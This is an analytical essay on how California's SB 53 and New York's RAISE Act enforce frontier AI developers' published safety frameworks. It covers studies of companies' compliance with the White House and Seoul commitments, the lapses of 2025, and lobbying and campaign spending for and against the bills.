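Despite these omissions, either law can enforce a promise as strict as the one in Seoul if a developer puts that promise in its framework. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. Both laws penalize failing to comply with one's own framework as a separate violation, alongside failing to publish a required document, making a false statement and failing to report an incident. If a company's framework says it will not release a model that crosses a given threshold, the company is legally required to keep that promise.

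The strength of the duty therefore depends on the company's wording. An attorney general can try to prove in court that a company broke a promise such as "we will not deploy", but "we aim to apply appropriate safeguards" is hard to breach. Neither statute sets a minimum level of precision, though a compliant document must address all ten subjects. The National Law Review's guidance on the RAISE Act advises companies to make their public commitments match their actual testing, approval and release practices, and to assign an owner to each commitment. A company can make the two match by improving its practices or by promising less.

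A developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days. Neither SB 53 nor the text passed by the New York State Legislature defines this phrase, so the developer first decides whether a change is material, and a court would decide only if the attorney general sued. No state office approves the change. The laws also set no standard for the justification, although a materially false one could violate the ban on misleading statements.

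The rule on explaining changes also has a source in the Seoul commitments. According to the preamble, the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, and the companies would explain their reasons in public updates. Read literally, that covers even the promise not to deploy, so a company could perhaps have dropped that promise without breaking the agreement, as long as it explained why. The statutes made the explanation a legal duty with a deadline. But they left out the outcome the companies had agreed to in Seoul however their approaches changed, which was to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". The statutes require a developer to keep describing how it manages risk, but no clause requires it to manage risk effectively.

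Both legislatures acknowledged this limit, though neither required developers to take due care. In finding (p) of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care". Finding 10 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act, is almost identical.

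### Three routes to releasing a model

Suppose a large frontier developer has promised in its framework not to release a model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon until it has installed a filter that blocks dangerous requests and outside testers have tried and failed to get around it. Its new model has this capability, the filter doesn't work yet, and a rival is about to launch a similar model.

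The developer can comply by waiting until the filter works. It then publishes its transparency report, releases the model and faces no penalty in either state. The delay costs it sales, but a rival's obligations depend on the rival's own framework. If that framework requires no filter, the rival can lawfully launch at once. The "level playing field" that California's sponsors described therefore applies to procedure. Every large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but safety standards can differ from one company to the next.

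The developer can also amend its framework to delete the filter requirement or replace it with something easier, such as monitoring users' accounts after release. If it makes the change before releasing the model, it has complied with the framework in force at release. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and as long as it does so truthfully, neither section 22757.15 of SB 53 nor section 1427 of the RAISE Act imposes a penalty.

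Amending the framework carries some risk. A framework must describe the criteria that trigger updates, so if the company has also written that only its board can approve a weaker safeguard, a chief executive who makes the change alone breaches the framework. The company has 30 days to publish an amendment, so it could in principle change its rules, release the model and explain the change weeks later. But it must publish its transparency report before or at release, including the steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements. A reader comparing that report with the old framework, still on the company's website, might notice that the filter was missing. The statutes do not specify which version counts as the framework during those weeks, so a cautious company would publish the amendment before the launch.

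Finally, the developer can release the model without the filter and leave its framework unchanged, which is a breach. In California the attorney general may sue for up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. In New York, section 1427 sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). Amending the framework after the release might not cure the breach, because the developer would already have broken the rule that applied when it released the model.

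If the developer admits in its transparency report that it skipped the filter, it gives the attorney general evidence of the violation, but if it claims to have followed its framework, it commits a second violation by making a false statement. If a court counted these as two violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million in California and, if the court treated the false statement as a "subsequent" violation, $4 million in New York. The smallest company subject to the penalties has revenue just over $500 million, so the two maximums together would be about 1.2 percent of its annual revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. However, neither statute has a rule for counting violations, and an attorney general might argue that each day of deployment, or each model, is a separate one.

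Neither penalty section provides for a court order to withdraw the model. Members of the public also cannot sue over the breach itself, because only the attorney general can bring the action in California and New York's law expressly creates no private right of action. A company that expects a launch to earn much more than the fine may be able to afford a breach. But it seems to have little reason to break its rule when it could amend the rule and release the same model without a fine. A company that publishes a weaker rule faces some embarrassment and perhaps pressure from legislators, customers and its own staff, and these are the main things preventing it from abandoning a safeguard.

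Companies may breach their frameworks more often through carelessness than deliberately. Engineers might skip a test because a deadline is close, or lawyers might forget that a sentence in the framework applies to a particular model. In such cases the company hasn't amended its framework because it did not know it needed to. The duty to comply matters here because it gives the company a reason to keep track of what it promised.

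If a developer only uses a model in-house, it owes no transparency report, because the statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party. It must still follow any commitments in its framework about internal use, but the public would have no document to check. The state would depend on the developer's confidential quarterly summary or on an employee coming forward. California's statute protects the employees most likely to know, while New York's has no equivalent protection but leaves intact the rights employees have under other laws.

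### Where the two laws differ

When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. To address this, the amendment brought the act close to California's law, but some differences remain.

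| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Describes" how the developer "approaches" each subject | "Describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
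| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state office agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes |
| Power to add duties by regulation | No general power | The state office may consider further reporting or publication requirements |

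The difference between California's "describes" and New York's "describes in detail" may matter more than lawyers have suggested. The two laws list the same subjects, and Morrison Foerster concluded that they mandate identical frameworks. But a company that wrote a single sentence on outside assessment could defend it more easily in California, where it need only describe its approach, than in New York, where the attorney general could argue that one sentence is not detailed. New York's "handles" also implies that the developer does something about the subject, whereas a decision to do nothing might count as an "approach" in California. No court has ruled on either phrase, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027. A company will probably publish one framework for both states, in which case New York's stricter wording would set the level of detail.

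California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred, so they cannot wait for an investigation to finish before reporting. A developer with models in both states will in practice work to the New York deadline. Neither deadline comes from the Seoul commitments, which contain no duty to report incidents.

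New York's escalating penalty also gives a company more reason to avoid repeated breaches of its framework. After the first violation, each further one can cost three times as much there as in California, though the penalties are still small relative to the largest developers' revenue.

New York's rulemaking power could take its law further from the companies' promises. Under section 1429, the new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident and a duty to send frameworks directly to the office. According to the National Law Review, the office's guidance already requires the internal-use summaries within 30 days after each quarter ends. In California, the Office of Emergency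 Services may adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, and the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the law's definitions. Any larger change in California would require new legislation.

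## Whether developers were already keeping their promises

The companies did not have to report on their voluntary commitments, so outside researchers relied on what each company chose to publish. By the end of 2025, they had compared this material with the White House and Seoul commitments and graded the companies' own frameworks. The leading developers could show that they had done most of what they promised in 2023, but many other signatories could show little. Most frameworks were too vague for outsiders to check whether the companies were following them.

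### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024: the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators quoted from the text, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models or limits access to model weights to staff who need it. For each company and indicator, two of the researchers separately read what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024 and gave a point if they found enough evidence. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

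The average score was 53.3 percent and the median was 50. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), with Amazon and Meta tied at 66.7. Apple came last with 13.3. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 40.7.

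The sponsors relied most on the promise to test models for danger, and companies scored an average of only 35 percent on it. But public evidence showed that all four companies Encode and Wiener's office named (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) had done both internal and external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk on the White House list, which includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

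Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, because they list Palantir among the companies scoring zero but give it full marks in their table of scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point. The highest average, 92.2 percent for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically.

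A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, also led the writing of the California working group's report, so the two documents are not independent arguments for disclosure.

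### The Seoul deadline

The promise made in Seoul is easier to check because it was to publish a framework by the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows 12 published frameworks. By the summit, 20 organisations had signed the commitments, including later signatories, and six of them had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. An earlier copy of the list also included Nvidia among the companies with no framework and showed only a draft from xAI.

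*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish a safety policy, including all three Chinese companies. This count matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter, grading what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six organisations an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework.

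The deadline probably prompted some companies to write frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was in 2025, the year the promise fell due, that companies announced more than half of the frameworks then in existence. Some would have written one anyway, and nobody has tried to estimate how many. Still, 12 of the 20 signatories eventually kept a promise that had a date and a yes-or-no test but no penalty, a better record than sceptics of voluntary commitments might expect.

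### What the frameworks commit a company to

A company can publish a framework without promising much in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same 12 frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving firm wording ("we will") higher scores than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

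Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54, so part of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting provisions that a competitor had already found workable.

The frameworks did best on how a company decides whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on specifying how much risk it will accept, usually because its framework relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits of risk management.

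A score of 18 percent is less bad than it sounds, because Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and expected low scores from such a young industry. They also took each document at face value, so a careful company with a short framework would score below a careless one with a long framework, and a threshold set too high to catch anything would still earn credit. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. I would put more weight on the wording problems they document than on the ranking, which differs between graders. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study but trailed it elsewhere.

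The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risk, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December. Reviewers graded eight companies on a wider range of safety practices, and overall grades ran from C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI to D- for Alibaba Cloud. The table shows grades from the safety frameworks category beside the two percentage scores for companies that appear in at least two of the three assessments.

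| Company | White House indicators with public evidence | Framework score (SaferAI) | Framework grade (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
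| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D+ |

The columns measure different things, so a company can score 80 percent in one and 34 percent in another without contradiction. Anthropic could show that it had done most of what it promised the White House, even though its framework fell well short of what regulators expect of an airline or a nuclear plant.

None of these researchers measured whether companies follow their frameworks, which is the main duty under both laws. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell, and names Anthropic and G42 as companies that had promised to commission independent reviews. For other companies, the public had to rely on the company's own statements.

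### Three lapses from 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025. The model card with its safety results is dated 16 April, 22 days later (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, 2025). In between, a Google spokesperson told reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming" (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

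Whether Google broke a promise depends on which one. The White House text commits companies to report publicly on their models but sets no date. In Seoul they promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, calls the late model card a violation of the "spirit" of that commitment, and so concedes that Google did not break its literal terms. PauseAI has a stronger case on commitment VIII, which covers the role of governments and other outsiders in assessment. Google added a mention of external testers on 28 April but did not name them or say whether any government was involved.

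SB 53 would settle when developers must report on a new model, but it would do less about the unnamed testers.

xAI missed a date that it had set itself. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which it published on 10 February, promised an updated version within three months. The date passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that May, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months late. In July, during the gap, the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through on its promise to share evaluation results. But the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI could argue that Grok 4 was already in development in February.

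OpenAI published the safety report on its Deep Research model weeks after launch, Fortune reported. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. The company was deciding for itself which models to report on. The laws use a computing threshold instead of leaving that choice to the developer, though a capable model below the threshold would still need no report.

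### Broken, vague and missing promises

A company may have a poor record on safety commitments because it broke one, because its commitments were too vague to break, or because it never made any. The laws have a different effect in each case.

The Seoul signatories that published no framework broke their promises most clearly, but the laws don't cover most of them. None of the six on METR's list is among the companies that Brookings named as covered by SB 53, and developers below the revenue threshold don't have to publish a framework. xAI is the most likely exception. It dated its next framework 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect.

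Vague promises are more common among the large developers. Google and OpenAI could each defend their late or missing reports by pointing to gaps in their promises. The frameworks contain many more gaps, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had widened. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, but the next version of its framework refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets the company weigh a model's risk against what competitors have already released.

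Neither company clearly justified these changes, according to Stelling and colleagues. The laws would require developers to justify material changes, but the attorney general would then have to enforce the weaker wording. The trend has continued. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

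Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and have published no framework, so neither broke a promise, though both got an F for frameworks in the December index. For a company like Alibaba, whose revenue is far above the threshold, a law that covered its models would create a new duty. The sponsors could not justify that duty by saying the company had already promised to do the same thing. They would have to argue that the models are dangerous or that competing developers should follow the same rules.

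### What the record does to the sponsors' argument

Uneven compliance supports the sponsors' argument that promises need a penalty, but it weakens their claim that the law adds no burden. The size of both effects depends on the company.

The four companies that the California sponsors named averaged 77 percent on the White House indicators. All four had published safety evaluations, which is close to what SB 53 asks for when a developer releases a model, so the claim of a light burden holds up fairly well for them. Companies lost points where public evidence was missing, and a company that runs its tests but does not publish them would mainly have to write them up. Since both laws are mostly about disclosure, scores based on public documents are a decent guide to how much extra paperwork the laws bring, but a poor guide to how much extra testing.

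Microsoft, which Brookings also expects SB 53 to cover, earned no point for reporting safety evaluations, so it might have more to do to comply. Any large developer that had said nothing about how it protects its model weights would also have more to do, because its framework must now describe that.

The case for a penalty is strongest against companies such as Mistral and Inflection, which the framework duty probably does not cover, and weaker against OpenAI and Anthropic, which it does. The sponsors could reply that companies that keep their promises voluntarily can later stop, and the rewritten frameworks support this reply better than the 2024 scores do.

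Most of this evidence came too late to have shaped the bills. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the only evidence available was press reports and the trackers of the Seoul deadline. Wang and colleagues published in August, a few weeks before California's final vote, and SaferAI's grades appeared in December, after Newsom had signed. Bores's claim that companies had failed to meet voluntary commitments is well supported if he meant the Seoul signatories as a group. But the evidence he gave was that labs had shortened their safety evaluations, which none of these researchers measured.

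The low framework scores also matter for how much the laws can enforce. Stelling and colleagues think fines may bring companies' practices closer to their commitments over time, but say it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Vague wording is hard to breach, so the companies that promised the most face the greatest risk of fines. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues graded its older Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive.

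## Which companies and trade groups opposed the bills

Wiener's office named four developers whose promises SB 53 would enforce. Anthropic endorsed the bill, OpenAI lobbied against it, Meta praised it after Newsom signed it, and Google did not appear on the legislature's lists of supporters or opponents. Most of the written opposition came from trade associations, which had made no such promises themselves, although some of their members had.

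### Positions on SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047 was "target No. 1 for Silicon Valley lobbyists", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and CCIA opposed it, Meta raised concerns, and Google asked for substantial changes.

Anthropic was the developer most sympathetic to the bill, but it gave only tentative support to an amended version in a letter to Newsom (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had seen "a good idea at the heart of it" but had "mixed feelings" because the field was moving so fast that precise mandatory tests would soon go out of date (KQED, *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

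### Who took a side on SB 53

In California, organisations send their positions on a bill to the committee hearing it, and committee staff publish lists of supporters and opponents. A group can also register as "oppose unless amended", meaning it will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes certain changes.

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) heard SB 53 on 16 July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and a coalition of technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. The committee staff's next analysis, dated 11 September, has longer lists of supporters and opponents. It records more than 50 supporters, including labour unions, child-safety groups, AI safety organisations and the University of California (California Assembly Committee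 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Anthropic was the only large AI developer on either list.

Nine organisations opposed SB 53 in September. Five opposed it outright: the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless amended.

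| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tentative support for an amended version | Endorsed it on 8 September |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it, but not on the lists |
| Meta | Raised concerns | Not on the lists; called it "a positive step" after signing |
| Google | Asked for substantial changes | Not on the lists |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against it | Not on the lists; helped launch a political committee against state AI laws |
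| CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

The lists show only who wrote to the legislature, and companies also lobby in other ways. OpenAI is on neither list, but it lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A developer can also let its trade association object on its behalf. Many members of CCIA and its allies had supported the White House commitments, so some companies that made those commitments probably belonged to groups that opposed the bills.

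The lists were also out of date and incomplete. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified its lists on 9 September but left out Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill the day before. It omitted the Chamber of Progress from the opponents, although it printed the group's letter of opposition.

Trade associations largely maintained their opposition to SB 53 despite amendments. Between July and September, the sponsors made thirteen changes that the committee's staff attributed to opposition concerns, including dropping audits and cutting the maximum penalty. No association that the staff had named in July dropped its opposition. The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, which were six days old. But on 29 September, when Newsom signed the bill, KQED still listed CalChamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group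 as opponents.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after Wiener's last amendments. Its central reason, which was close to the sponsors' argument, was that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" (Anthropic, 2025). It cited its own safety framework and system cards, and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

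The sponsors usually described what companies had promised, while Anthropic described what companies were doing. Anthropic's description better supports the claim that the bill adds little burden, because a company can promise a test without running it. It was also generous to Microsoft. Wang and colleagues had found no public safety evaluations for Microsoft by the end of 2024, though the company had since published a framework.

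Anthropic also argued that without the law, developers with increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic expected to benefit from this "level playing field", since the law would make rivals publish what Anthropic already publishes and require relatively little extra work from Anthropic. Amodei seemed aware that the argument might look self-interested. He told KQED that SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it treated small companies differently, and that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

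The company praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress. It also wanted SB 53 to go further. It thought developers should have to disclose more about their tests and safeguards, regulators should be able to update the rules, and the computing threshold might miss some powerful models.

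Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is good evidence that a company covered by the law accepted the argument that the bill would enforce promises developers had already made, but only for the September version. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have endorsed the stronger July version.

### OpenAI's alternative

In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, did not mention SB 53 by name in the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and had committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards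 and Innovation on testing models for national security risks.

SB 53's sponsors argued that California could enforce companies' existing promises with little added burden. OpenAI's Lehane argued that California did not need to add its own requirements because the company had already accepted similar duties elsewhere. A company could therefore acknowledge its commitments and still oppose the bill.

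Unlike the bill, Lehane's proposal would have left California with nothing to enforce once a developer signed the European code or a federal testing agreement. That might not matter much for the European code, because the EU can enforce the AI Act behind it. A federal testing agreement is weaker. A developer could have met California's requirements by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, without publishing a framework or being liable for breaking one. That would have replaced one voluntary commitment with another, when the sponsors were trying to move away from voluntary commitments.

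Lehane also argued that federal agencies have the security clearances and expertise to test models for national security risks, and that states do not. This is a fair point about testing, but under SB 53 the state only has to hold companies to their own frameworks, not test models.

In the rest of the letter, Lehane asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies are "in a better position to bear". He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law under which projects in the state undergo environmental review. He also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if their American competitors had to. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and warned of a "patchwork of state rules", with about 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures that year.

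Lehane closed by saying OpenAI would be excited to consider being the first to sign a "California Approach" based on these other standards. This would have been another voluntary commitment, whereas the bill would require a document that the state could enforce.

### What the trade associations objected to

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 in a joint letter, most of which the Assembly committee printed. They thanked Wiener for recent improvements and concentrated on the bill's details. They first objected to its focus on "large developers". They argued that small companies can build powerful and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and that a rule based on revenue would miss them. They quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

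This criticism of whom the bill regulates is reasonable but exaggerates the gap, because smaller frontier developers still have reporting duties.

The associations wanted rules based on a model's risk, whoever builds it. Such rules would reach companies like DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, so the sponsors could not have defended them as enforcing existing promises. The sponsors would have had to argue instead that the models were dangerous, and the associations had already conceded much of that argument when they wrote of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

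The other objections concerned the cost of complying:

- Sending the state a summary of internal-use risks every three months was unnecessary, and hackers or foreign governments might get hold of the summaries.
- Developers should not have to justify redactions.
- Existing whistleblower law already covered AI safety, and "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test.
- A fine of up to $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

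The last of these points is the most relevant to the sponsors' case because it concerns the legal exposure that a statute adds even for a company that keeps its promises. The associations didn't frame it that way, though doing so would have answered the sponsors on their own terms.

Supporters of SB 53 made an argument that its opponents could have used against it. In a letter that the Senate's analysts printed, the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, and its allies wrote that the requirement to publish a safety framework was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". They also called the bill's requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The three associations did not respond to this argument in the passages that the committee reproduced.

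In 2024, CCIA offered to support legislation the following year if it was "something similar" to the White House commitments. SB 53 was roughly that kind of bill, but CCIA opposed it unless amended, which is hard to reconcile with the offer. CCIA could fairly reply that the White House commitments never included incident reports, whistleblower rules or fines. A trade association that offers to support a future bill may have a much narrower one in mind than the sponsors do.

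The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill. In a letter printed by the Senate's analysts, it argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and covered hypothetical scenarios, including models evading human control. It wrote that planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario" would take developers' time away from demonstrable harms, and that uncertainty about liability could push AI development out of the state.

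Parts of that letter addressed an outdated version of the bill. The Chamber of Progress criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but by July the bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations instead. It also warned of a heavy burden on startups, although the September amendments limited the framework duty to companies with revenue above $500 million. It did not explain why writing a framework was impractical when a dozen companies had already written one. Its stronger argument was that publishing safeguards may help attackers find gaps in them, whereas a voluntary framework lets the developer decide how much to disclose.

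### The votes

The Senate first passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025, by 37 votes to 0, but that vote is poor evidence of support for the final law because Wiener did not add the framework duty until July.

The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on 16 July, with the new framework duty in it. The first vote against came on 29 August, when another Assembly committee passed it 11 to 1. According to LegiScan, the full Assembly approved it 59 to 7 on 12 September, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 the next day. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives the Assembly vote as 45 to 7, but this was probably an early tally, because its analysts noted that the roll call was not yet available.

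These vote margins are a weak measure of industry pressure. The legislature had also passed SB 1047 comfortably, but its opponents won a veto from the governor, so it made sense for Lehane to address his August letter to Newsom.

### New York and the campaign against Bores

On the day Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Gounardes's office announced that he and Bores had passed the bill "despite ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists", who it said had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it. The release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), names no company and does not break down the spending. It is a sponsor's account of his own victory, so it is better evidence that opponents fought the bill than of how much they spent.

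OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and both called for federal legislation. The version Hochul had agreed with the legislature largely matched SB 53, which was about to apply to them anyway, so they gave up little by supporting it. Their statements therefore don't show what they thought of the much stricter June 2025 bill.

The most expensive opposition came from Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers, including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity, launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding, according to Rogelberg. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also gave money. By June 2026 the committee had backed candidates in nearly 30 races, according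 to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

When the group campaigned against Bores, who was running for a Manhattan seat in Congress, its leaders argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress and open "the door for China", TechRepublic reports. This argument did not address Bores's claim that the bill only put the companies' commitments into law. If the main objection is that states should not regulate AI at all, it applies whether or not a state bill repeats a company's promise.

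Leading the Future spent about $8 million campaigning against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores's AI legislation had "angered" the group, and described the group as underwritten by investors in OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund the campaign, although the company itself expressed support for the law.

Super PACs favouring AI safety rules, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Micah Lasher beat Bores in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, by 39 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Associated Press count in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

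The campaign against Bores removed one sponsor of the law from the race but did not elect an opponent of it, so the result was not a defeat for AI regulation. Lasher, who won, pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He was also the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million in support of him.

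Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". On this view, the backers of Leading the Future wanted to warn legislators that the industry would target anyone who led a push for regulation without its input. The timing fits, since Hochul had signed the final version of the RAISE Act before the primary and Bores's defeat could not change it. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Bores gave a similar account in his concession speech, saying that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". It is too early to tell whether the example will deter other legislators.

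Kovacevich also thought that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic. Without the company's efforts to advance these laws, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". He leads a group that opposed SB 53, so he has an interest in blaming its most prominent corporate supporter. But if he is even partly right, Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53 while also helping to provoke an expensive campaign against similar bills.

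### How far opposition fell

The developers softened their positions the most. Anthropic went from tentative support to endorsement, and OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 by name to asking for a way to avoid state rules in general. Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, but that is weak evidence of what it wanted while the bill was pending, since a company gains little by attacking a law it must now obey. Google's silence is harder to interpret.

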